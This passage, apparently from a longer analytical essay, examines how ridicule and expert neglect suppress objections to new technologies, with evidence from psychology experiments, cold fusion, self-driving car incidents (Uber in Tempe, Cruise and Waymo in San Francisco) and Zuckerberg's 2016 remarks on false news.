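Research on workplaces suggests why people might show similar caution outside a laboratory. The management researcher Amy Edmondson uses *psychological safety* to mean a team's shared belief that members can ask a question or admit a mistake without others holding it against them. She argues that people keep quiet because a question could make them look ignorant and a criticism could make them look negative. McDonald's "I may be naive", on the night before the Challenger launch, looks like a way of admitting ignorance before anyone could accuse him of it. In Edmondson's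 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety sought feedback, asked for help and discussed errors more. This is a correlation, and she measured each team's general atmosphere rather than ridicule, so the study can't show that ridicule silenced anyone.

### Mockery and people's opinions

In the best-known experiment on rude comments about a new technology, bystanders did not simply drift towards whichever side was laughing. Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014), in *The “Nasty Effect”*, chose nanotechnology, the manipulation of materials at the smallest scales, because most people knew little about it. Participants read a balanced article, followed by readers' comments that were either civil or rude.

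The rude comments polarised readers' views of the risk, according to how religious they were and whether they already supported nanotechnology. Anderson and colleagues had expected that readers who met hostility might rely on their own values instead of the information in front of them. According to a UW-Madison announcement (2013), name-calling could make the risk seem higher or lower, depending on the reader's existing attitude. The announcement gave the sample size as 2,338 Americans. In a radio interview broadcast as WFDD's *Nasty effect how comments color comprehension*, Brossard gave it as "more than 1,000" and described the rude comments as "quite tame".

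A replication in Zurich only partly succeeded. *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Does the 'nasty effect' exist?", 2020) reports a survey experiment in which 162 people were assigned to either nanotechnology or nuclear power. Rude comments had no detectable effect on the perceived risks of nanotechnology. For nuclear power, their effect depended on the reader's prior attitude. This is weak evidence against the original finding because the sample was small. If people were divided evenly between the two technologies and between civil and rude comments, each group had about 40 members. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which would be a large effect for a few comments under an article.

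*Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) tested more directly whether ridicule can weaken a belief. The study recruited 813 Hungarians and analysed the 709 who listened to their recordings to the end. Everyone first heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that bankers, Jews and the European Union were secretly exploiting Hungary. They then heard one of four other recordings: a rebuttal with facts and figures, a speech making fun of people who believe such things, an appeal for sympathy with the groups accused, or a weather forecast. They answered eight questions about the conspiracy theory before and after the second recording.

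The table gives the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Positive numbers mean less belief in the conspiracy.

| Second recording | Drop in belief from before to after | Difference from the weather forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | 0.13 | 0.27 (*p* = 0.011) |
| Ridicule of believers | 0.11 | 0.20 (*p* = 0.059) |
| Sympathy for the accused | 0.05, not significant | 0.10 (*p* = 0.333) |

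Ridicule lowered belief by about 3 points on a scale 80 points wide. The difference between ridicule and the weather forecast narrowly missed statistical significance. The rebuttal had a slightly larger effect, but not by enough to show that argument works better than ridicule.

The ridiculing speech also pointed out the same logical flaws as the rebuttal, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the jokes from that of the arguments. Leaving out people who stopped listening may also have made ridicule look more effective than it was, if some believers stopped because it insulted them. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond the session. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O’Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 experiments with 7,179 participants in total, and only this one tested ridicule.

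Newer experiments look at what bystanders think of the person being mocked. Kellogg Insight's *Does Satire Soften the Blow of Criticism?* (2025) describes a series by the researchers Hooria Jazaieri and Derek Rucker. More than 1,300 people watched a video criticising one of twenty well-known men, either directly or through parody. They rated the two kinds of video as equally critical but gave the men a worse reputation after the parodies. The videos presumably differed in other ways as well, so a second experiment used a photograph of the football manager José Mourinho with a satirical headline, a directly critical one or none. Among nearly 300 people, the satirical headline again did the most damage, and an invented person fared the same way. (Kellogg Insight doesn't give the size of these effects.)

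Jazaieri and Rucker think satire makes its targets seem less human. In a further test, 185 people rated Mourinho less capable of higher thought, intention and emotion after the satirical headline than after the critical one. Being seen this way would be a serious handicap for someone trying to explain a technical objection. The researchers worry that satire may leave its targets less able to defend themselves, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The effect may be easy to reverse, though. When people imagined a pleasant conversation with another target, a former head of the e-cigarette company Juul, satire did no more harm than direct criticism.

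Joking can also make people trust the joker somewhat less. In *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025) had 723 people listen to a scientist talking about renewable energy. Those who heard a version with satire found the scientist more aggressive, and people who found the scientist aggressive tended to trust the scientist less.

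### Experts who stay away

Experts can also ignore an objection without anyone making a joke about it. In 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government restricted sheep sales and said at first that this would last about three weeks. Its scientists had assumed that the caesium would soon bind to the soil, as it does in clay. But in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, it kept passing into the plants that the sheep ate, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

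The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and concluded that the scientists had repeatedly disregarded what the farmers knew. In one trial, scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would reduce the contamination. The farmers, who were experts on sheep though not on caesium, objected that hill sheep do badly when fenced in, which would spoil the results. The scientists went ahead anyway, and later dropped the trial for much the same reason. They seem to have overlooked the farmers rather than laughed at them, so the case suggests that experts may neglect a plain objection without ridiculing it, because they don't think the speaker knows anything relevant.

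Scientists may also avoid a subject because they fear for their own reputations. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, uses the term *reputation trap* for a subject with such a bad name that anyone who takes it seriously gets a bad name too. People who already work on the subject can't argue their way out of the bad reputation, because nobody respects them enough to listen.

Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion, which normally requires enormous heat, at room temperature. Most groups that tried to reproduce the result failed. According to *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2025), the claim was widely thought false within months and had also become disreputable.

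Price accepts that failed replications were a reason to doubt cold fusion in 1989. He objects that scientists ignored positive results that other laboratories reported later, because they considered the field pseudoscience on the basis of the 1989 failures. A failure to replicate is always provisional, so the new results were a reason to look again. Price also blames words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience", which he calls *epistemic slurs* because they express contempt for people as well as doubt about their evidence, and anybody can use them without understanding the science.

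Other writers think scientists had good reasons to reject cold fusion. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a reply to Price on the blog Why Evolution Is True, points out that nobody had detected the gamma rays the process should produce. *The unscientific history of cold fusion* (2024) concludes that the 1989 claims were unfounded, and treats how the evidence was presented as a lesson in unscientific methods.

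Price's own experience also shows that such a trap can be useful, because it can save people the expense of looking into doubtful claims. In 2015 he was impressed by reports about a reactor built by the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi, and had bet a physicist friend a dinner on it. Rossi's backers then refused to pay him an $89 million success fee after a year-long test, and he sued them but settled. In 2017 Price flew to Stockholm for a demonstration and came away without much confidence in it.

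Price agrees that reputation traps usually help science by keeping it stable. He thinks they do harm when wrongly dismissing an idea would be far worse than investigating it for nothing, as with a possible source of clean energy or a possible catastrophe. The driverless car company likewise had to weigh the effort of checking for a problem against the harm of missing one.

### From a joke to a neglected topic

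Someone who accepts all this might suspect that ridicule can make a subject look less serious than it is, in five steps.

1. A prominent person jokes about people who worry about a certain danger.
2. Bystanders avoid saying anything that might make them the next target.
3. Specialists who could study the danger work on something else.
4. Few papers on it appear.
5. People cite the lack of papers as proof that the danger isn't serious, which makes the next joke easier.

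The evidence for these links varies a lot.

| Link | Best evidence | Grade | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes make bystanders conform | Two experiments by one team | Moderate | None |
| Conformity keeps specialists away | Personal accounts | Weak | Personal accounts |
| Avoidance leaves a thin literature | Common sense and the history of cold fusion | Moderate | Mixed |
| People cite the thin literature as proof | Scattered examples | Weak | One similar example |

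Even if each of the four links independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be only 24%.

People often joke about claims they think are silly. In a study of Danish tweets about face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, 62% of the replies that rejected false claims derided or stigmatised the person making them, and only 28% included a counterargument, according to the University of Copenhagen (2022). The published study, *Ridiculing the “tinfoil hats”*, notes that the mockery left the other side's concerns unaddressed, but it doesn't measure whether reading the tweets made anyone more reluctant to speak.

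The evidence that conformity leads to avoidance comes from what scientists say about their own fields. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory that took up cold fusion, said people had considered it "a career ender". Price recalls telling the astronomer Martin Rees in 2012 that some of the topics for their planned research centre on existential risk seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project was important. They hoped to use Cambridge's reputation to make the neglected topics more respectable. In 2017 the centre held a workshop where AI risk researchers and others described similar trouble in their own work.

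These people are well placed to know, but most of them also think their subject deserves more attention, and blaming a bad reputation is more comfortable than blaming weak evidence. A better test would compare what young researchers choose to work on after seeing a senior colleague mock a topic with what similar researchers choose when they haven't seen this.

A topic that fewer people study will almost inevitably have fewer papers, and editors can reduce the number further. Two Swedish physicists who proposed an explanation of Rossi's results reported that a journal declined to send their paper to reviewers and that a preprint server refused to host it. But research can continue despite a bad reputation if someone funds it. Google spent $10 million on cold fusion research from 2015 and published the results in *Nature* in 2019, having found no sign of the effect that Fleischmann and Pons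 claimed. Research on AI safety also grew while people were still mocking it. A topic can also have few papers for reasons other than ridicule. A US government energy agency described cold fusion as stuck because nobody could develop an experiment that worked on demand without proper funding, and nobody would provide that funding without such an experiment.

For the last link, Price quotes a remark in *New Scientist* that "not many respectable scientists would touch cold fusion". The remark presents scientists' avoidance of a subject as a reason to avoid it. In his essay on AI, Price quotes a similar comment from a 2023 *Washington Post* article, that the idea of existential risk from AI came from thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture". Nobody seems to have counted how often people argue this way.

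A lack of papers about a possible danger can be good evidence that it isn't real. Suppose researchers who felt free to write would publish an average of five papers on a danger if it were real and one if it were imaginary. If papers appear at random (following a Poisson distribution), the chance of finding none is 0.7% for a real danger and 37% for an imaginary one. An empty literature is then about 55 times as likely if the danger is imaginary, which makes it strong evidence. Now suppose ridicule prevents nine out of ten of these papers from being written in both cases. The chance of finding none rises to 61% for a real danger and 90% for an imaginary one. An empty literature is now only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is imaginary, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the danger is real.

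Ridicule can suppress false beliefs as well as true ones. Janes and Olson's viewers moved towards wrong scores, but the Hungarians moved away from a false conspiracy theory. If Fleischmann and Pons were mistaken, the jokes about cold fusion may have saved some chemists from wasting their careers. The same pressure could affect people who doubt the warnings about AI. A junior researcher at an AI safety organisation where everyone laughs at the sceptics might keep her doubts to herself, and her colleagues might take her silence for agreement, though nobody has measured this either.

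## Self-driving cars: jaywalkers, fire engines and dark traffic lights

Nobody knows how many doubts about AI go unspoken, but people have voiced many about self-driving cars, and investigators have recorded in detail what some of those cars later did. Three of these doubts are questions any driver might ask: what if someone crosses in the wrong place, will the cars block fire engines, and what if the traffic lights fail?

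### What if someone crosses in the wrong place?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot with no crossing. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if needed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). At 44 miles an hour, the car needed about 135 feet to stop, even within the limits Uber had set on how hard the software could brake. The sensors gave enough warning, but the software failed to predict where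 she was going.

To predict an object's path, the software first labelled it a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then combined the usual goal for that kind of object with the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it assumed the object would stay where it was. The NTSB's timeline shows how these rules affected the predictions of Herzberg's path.

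| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
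| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

To see why losing the earlier positions matters, suppose a woman is 28 feet to the left of a car's path and walking towards it at 5 feet per second. Half a second later she is 25.5 feet away. If the software keeps both positions, it can work out her speed and predict that she will reach the car's path in about five seconds, but if it keeps only the second, it can't tell that she is moving.

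The software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. A steady "pedestrian" label might have saved her, because the software could then have predicted her path from her speed. It also didn't treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. By the end of that second the car could no longer avoid Herzberg, and Uber hadn't designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the car sounded an alarm and started to slow down gently.

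Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own automatic braking, because its radar might have interfered with Uber's. That left the employee in the driver's seat to prevent a crash, and she was looking down at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety management, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. An attentive driver would probably have had time to react. In a test at the same spot four nights later, a police officer driving the car could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

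People at Uber had thought of jaywalkers. Trainers used motorised dummies to prepare the test drivers for them, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the software was in control. The cars had travelled that route about 50,000 times. The experts had indeed "thought of that", but they had left the problem to the person in the driver's seat. A few months before the crash, Uber had removed the second employee from each car to put more cars on the road.

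The NTSB described neglect rather than mockery. The closest thing to a dismissal came from Arizona's oversight committee for self-driving cars. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the committee met only twice. A member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' self-driving laws stifled innovation without making anyone much safer.

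Once Uber's engineers took responsibility for the problem after the crash, they needed about six months to solve it. They changed the software to treat jaywalking as a possible goal and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time.

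In August 2018, Andrew Ng suggested that pedestrians should help solve the problem that jaywalkers pose for self-driving cars. Ng, who had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, ran a fund that invested in the self-driving company Drive.AI. He told the Los Angeles Times that his message to people was "Please be lawful and please be considerate". He argued that people have always adapted to new forms of transport. They learned not to stand in front of trains, and to drive carefully near school buses because children might run out.

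There is something to this. The historian Peter Norton told the newspaper that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States only because carmakers lobbied for it in the early 1920s, so pedestrians have changed their habits for a machine before. In Germany, pedestrian deaths fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016, after campaigns against jaywalking. (Roads and cars changed a lot in those 46 years too, so the campaigns may deserve only a little of the credit.)

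But a train stays on its track, so people know where not to stand, whereas a self-driving car can turn up on any street. Advice is also least likely to reach the people who need it most. Herzberg was already breaking Arizona law by crossing where she did, and the NTSB thought drugs might have impaired her judgement. Uber and Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google, didn't adopt Ng's position. Both told the newspaper they wanted cars that could handle the world as it is.

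The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied with ridicule in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. Ng had told another reporter that governments should ask people to be lawful and considerate, "rather than building AI to solve the pogo stick problem". Brooks pretended not to believe Ng had said this and attributed it to a "Professor Confused". He sarcastically called it an excellent idea for the government to outlaw drunk driving and ask everyone to obey, adding, "Oh, wait…"

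The joke's argument is that people break traffic laws even when governments ask them not to, so a car that is safe only among law-abiding people isn't safe. The argument is good and applies directly to what happened in Tempe. Brooks was less fair when he wrote that the cars would be "licensed to kill you", because Ng had said nothing like that. One of Brooks's readers interpreted Ng more mildly, as meaning that no car can avoid somebody who jumps out from behind a parked bus on a pogo stick. That is true, but Herzberg was in the open, and the radar had detected her from 350 feet.

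### Will the cars block fire engines?

By the summer of 2023, Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise were running driverless cars in San Francisco. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) was about to vote on whether to let both companies charge fares throughout the city at any hour. Three days before the vote, the city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the commissioners that her staff had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with their work. The count had been 50 a week earlier, according to the local news site Mission Local.

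Cars had blocked fire stations and forced fire engines to go around the block. One had parked between a fire engine and a burning vehicle, and another had driven over a hose at a fire. When it asked the CPUC to reconsider its decision, San Francisco (2023) explained that a wheel can catch an empty hose and drag it, sweeping firefighters off their feet, and that a full hose can burst, which cuts off the water.

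The companies offered to teach firefighters how to deal with the cars. Cruise had made a short video about disabling a car that was blocking the road, which took three or four people. The video gave a phone number to call first. Darius Luttropp, the deputy fire chief, answered that firefighters often don't have a phone with them at an emergency. Nicholson said that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles". Like Ng's advice to pedestrians, the offer would have made other people responsible for a fault in the cars.

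On 10 August the CPUC approved the companies' plans by three votes to one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). Commissioner John Reynolds said in the CPUC's announcement (2023) that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed in their potential to make roads safer. Reynolds had been a lawyer for Cruise until 2021, which might be a reason to check his optimism but is hardly a reason to doubt his admission that the data were missing.

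A week later, a Cruise car failed to give way to a fire department vehicle answering an emergency call with its lights and sirens on, and the two collided. The next day the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) halved Cruise's fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, dismissed the criticism. "Anything that we do differently than humans is being sensationalized," he told the Washington Post in September. OODA Loop's *Cruise CEO says backlash to driverless cars is ‘sensationalism’* attributes to him the view that much of the anger came from "anti-robot bias". Later that month he told a technology conference that cities serious about safety should be "rolling out the red carpet" for the cars, according to Mission Local (2023).

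Vogt probably had a point about the press, which covers a robot car stuck in wet concrete but usually ignores a human driver who does the same. But the fire department's evidence came from 55 reports that firefighters had written as part of their job, not from the press. Vogt could have rebutted them by showing that human drivers hold up fire engines just as often per mile. The city couldn't make that comparison because the companies didn't publish how often their cars stopped unexpectedly. The City and County of San Francisco's *CPUC Status Conference* (2023) says "SF doesn't know" how many such stops there had been.

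Vogt also argued that the critics were talking about "a 15-minute traffic delay" in exchange for a large public benefit. Cruise had told the CPUC that its staff took an average of 14 minutes to fetch a stranded car, so his figure was about right. But Nicholson had already testified that a fire can double in size in one minute. At that rate, a three-minute delay could leave firefighters with a fire eight times as large. Vogt's argument works for commuters but not for the people the fire department was worried about.

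The number of cars also matters. The fire department had recorded about 50 incidents in 2023 by early August, when Cruise had permits for about 300 cars in the city. Vogt had told investors in July that a city like San Francisco could absorb "several thousand". If the number of incidents grew in proportion to the fleet, 3,000 cars would cause about 500 incidents in the same number of months.

On 2 October 2023 a Cruise car was involved in a much worse accident, though not the kind the fire department had warned about. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which couldn't avoid hitting her too. The car stopped, but because its software had classified the crash as a side impact, it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

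The next morning, Cruise staff briefed officials without mentioning the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew about it. They played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but in three of the meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Cruise hired a law firm to investigate and later published its findings. The lawyers didn't find that anyone had meant to deceive the regulators. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality, and found that managers were fixated on correcting press reports that the Cruise car had caused the accident.

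Those press reports were wrong, since the human driver had caused the accident. Cruise's managers had a justified complaint about their critics, but they focused on it so much that they left out the most important thing their own car had done. Blaming this omission on Vogt's remark about sensationalism would go too far, but the remark and the managers' response both treated public criticism mainly as a publicity problem.

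The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise then grounded its whole fleet. Vogt resigned on 20 November (Fortune, 2023). Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator, and agreed in 2024 to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

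The fire department eventually got much of what it had asked for in its August 2023 slides, including quicker ways to keep cars out of emergency areas and quicker communication with the companies. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on both in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can electronically declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. Companies must also give emergency workers a way to move the cars by hand. Finally, they must submit a *safety case*, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

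Police also gained a way to report driverless cars that break traffic laws. From 1 July 2026, officers could issue notices to the companies, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The rules came almost three years after Nicholson's testimony, and in the meantime the problem she described had come back on a larger scale.

### What if the traffic lights fail?

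Waymo had a good answer to this question. Its cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, much like the cars of the imaginary engineer at the public meeting. This approach has the same weakness in a citywide power cut. San Francisco's officials had already raised part of the problem in August 2023, in slides that listed "Traffic Signal Outages" among the occasions when a traffic officer can't leave a junction to talk to a company's remote staff about a single car.

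On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They coped well for the first few hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

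But sometimes a car stopped at a dark junction and sent a request for Waymo's remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. At about 5 pm the requests began to arrive much faster than usual, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

This can happen quite suddenly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has 20 remote staff who each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. During a blackout, each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving, then stops until someone answers.

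With 420 cars, about 400 are driving at any moment and 20 are waiting. The 400 moving cars send 40 requests a minute, which is the most the staff can answer. If the company adds more cars, still only 400 can be moving at once, and the rest stand in the road.

| Cars in the blackout | Cars moving | Cars standing still | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 200 | 10 | 30 seconds |
| 420 | 400 | 20 | 30 seconds |
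| 500 | 400 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 800 | 400 | 400 | 10 minutes |

(These figures leave out chance, which would cause a few longer waits even with a small fleet.)

Doubling the fleet from 210 to 420 doesn't change the waiting time, so a company that tested its system at either size would conclude that it worked. Nearly doubling it again, to 800, leaves half the cars stuck. The company could fix this by hiring almost twice as many staff, or by having the cars ask less often. If each car sent a request only after 40 minutes of driving, 800 cars would send about 20 requests a minute and the queue would disappear.

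Waymo's own explanation is similar. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and it said they had worked well in smaller outages. It has since set up an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's trouble during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

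Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. That count overstates the problem, since some of the cars were just in traffic and more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, fewer than 64 stops, somebody had to come and move the car.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how some of the stopped cars obstructed emergency crews. One blocked firefighters arriving at the burning substation, and another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. The hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

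The city admitted that it couldn't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout. Emergency services received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. Even so, the city counted 42 incidents involving the cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday.

Waymo told the CPUC that the circumstances had presented "a novel challenge". The city replied that "we know that" power cuts and earthquakes will happen, whether a company calls them novel challenges or edge cases. The city is right to distinguish these claims, because an event can be rare on any given day and still be almost certain to happen eventually, especially in a city with San Francisco's history of earthquakes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) added that an earthquake could leave hundreds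 of frozen robotaxis in the way of emergency crews.

At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. It also agreed with the city that it had relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Nicholson had made the same complaint about babysitting in 2023. By the 2026 hearing, the critics were the ones ridiculing the cars. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, showed a video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind what he called "helpless Waymos", according to *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026).

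### Musk's argument that criticism kills

Some defenders of self-driving cars have argued that critics are dangerous. In October 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, complained that reporters wrote about the few crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and ignored the 1.2 million people who die on the roads every year. If a negative article dissuades people from using an autonomous vehicle, he told them, "you're killing people". He then said "Next question", according to The Independent's *Elon Musk warns that people thinking negatively about self-driving cars could kill*.

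The argument has three premises.

1. Negative articles dissuade people from using autonomous vehicles.
2. Those people would be safer in autonomous vehicles than driving themselves.
3. Someone who writes an article that leads to more deaths is killing people.

Conclusion: people who write negative articles about autonomous vehicles are killing people.

Musk stated premise 1 as an "if" and gave no evidence for it. Frightening stories plausibly put some people off self-driving cars, but we would need survey or sales data to know how many, and for how long.

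It was too early to assert premise 2 in 2016. Musk's evidence was that Teslas had driven 222 million miles on Autopilot with one confirmed death, as AP's *Tesla CEO* reported. At the average US rate of 2.16 deaths per 200 million miles, one would expect about 2.4 deaths over that distance. But if Autopilot were exactly as dangerous as average driving, there would be a 31% chance of one death or none (assuming deaths follow a Poisson distribution). The comparison was also unfair, because people used Autopilot mainly on highways and had to supervise it. Raj Rajkumar, who led autonomous-vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon, called the claim "too premature".

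There was better evidence for the weaker claim that computers could already make human drivers safer. The same news report cited a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that automatic braking cut front-into-rear crashes in half. That finding didn't show that computers could replace human drivers.

Premise 3 leaves out the lives that an article might save. Suppose self-driving cars halve the death rate, as Musk hoped, to about 0.54 deaths per 100 million miles. An article that scares people into driving 100 million miles themselves would then lead to about half an extra death. Suppose the article also shames the company into fixing a fault that causes a tenth of the deaths in its cars. Over the next 2 billion miles, the cars would have had about 11 deaths without the fix, so the fix saves about one life, twice the number lost. With different numbers the article could do more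 harm than good, but nobody can tell without asking whether the fault is real.

The argument's worst flaw as a response to critics is that it is about the effects of their criticism and gives no reason to think the criticism is false. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harm has the same flaw. Patrick George and Michael Ballaban, of the car website Jalopnik, called Musk's view "an abdication of responsibility". They also wondered whether it came from "pathological defensiveness", but that is a remark about Musk's character and doesn't affect the argument either.

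Premise 2 looks much better ten years later, at least for one company. By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles fully autonomously, and its studies have found far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is strong evidence against the broad objection that machines can't drive safely. Anyone who put off riding in a Waymo because of that objection probably took a greater risk by driving instead.

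The finding can't be extended to Uber's test cars or Tesla's Autopilot, which used different software under different rules. It is also weak evidence about deaths, which are rare even among human drivers, at about one per 100 million miles by the rate used in 2016. And it counts only crashes, so it leaves out an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late. The injuries prevented probably outweigh the harm from delays so far by a wide margin. But San Francisco didn't have to accept the delays to get fewer injuries, because a company can answer its hotline within 30 seconds without making its cars worse at avoiding crashes.

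## Social media: false news, children's health and two kinds of dismissal

Investigators could work out what Uber's car did during the 5.6 seconds before it hit Elaine Herzberg. Nobody can trace Facebook's effect on an election or a teenager's depression as precisely, because both have many causes and can't be rerun without Facebook. So companies can dismiss objections to social media more easily, and critics have more trouble showing that the companies were wrong.

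Two simple objections to social media are that false news on Facebook affected the 2016 US presidential election and that social media harms children. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, called the claim about the election crazy and later regretted the word. People who doubt the claim about children more often call it a moral panic, and some of them have support from large studies.

### False news and the 2016 election

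On 10 November 2016, two days after Donald Trump won, the writer David Kirkpatrick interviewed Zuckerberg at a technology conference in California. Kirkpatrick brought up critics who thought Facebook had let too many fake stories through. Zuckerberg called it "a pretty crazy idea" that fake news on Facebook had "influenced the election in any way", according to the transcript published by Poynter (2016). Kirkpatrick said he didn't disagree, although several technology journalists at the conference had told him they were worried about it.

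The word "crazy" made the critics look foolish, but Zuckerberg also gave reasons. He said fake news was a very small part of what people saw on Facebook, and that people vote based on their own lives. He accused the critics of "a certain profound lack of empathy" for thinking fake news was the only reason anyone could have voted for Trump. He also asked why there would be fake news on one side but not the other.

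The charge about empathy replaces the objection with a much weaker one. False news could influence an election without being anybody's only reason for voting, just as a television advert can. His question about the two sides was fair, but the evidence showed an imbalance between them. The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow collected 156 false election stories for *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017). Facebook users had shared the 115 stories that favoured Trump about 30 million times, and the 41 that favoured Hillary Clinton about 7.6 million times.

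Two days after the interview, Zuckerberg posted that "more than 99% of what people see is authentic" (quoted in Morris, 2016, *Zuckerberg Responds to Accusations that Facebook Influenced the Election*). But this was a percentage of everything on Facebook, including holiday photographs and birthday wishes. Suppose someone sees 1,000 posts, 50 of them about the election, and the only false ones are 10 of those 50. Then 99% of all the posts are authentic, but a fifth of the election posts are false.

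In September 2017, after evidence of Russian attempts to mislead voters had come out, Zuckerberg wrote of his earlier remark, "Calling that crazy was dismissive and I regret it." Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg explains post-election comments he now 'regrets'* reprinted the statement. The claim he was rejecting had changed since he first made the remark.

| Date | Claim he rejected | What he said about it |
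|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2016 | False news on Facebook influenced the election "in any way" | "A pretty crazy idea" |
| 12 November 2016 | Hoaxes changed the outcome | "Extremely unlikely" |
| September 2017 | Misinformation changed the outcome | He regretted calling this crazy, but Facebook's other effects "played a far bigger role" |

It is much easier to influence an election than to change who wins it. By 2017 Zuckerberg remembered himself as dismissing only the stronger claim, that false news had changed who won, and he still doubted it. He took back the insult but didn't concede that the critics were right. The news about Russia didn't prove them right either, because it showed only that somebody had tried to influence voters.

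### What the election studies measured

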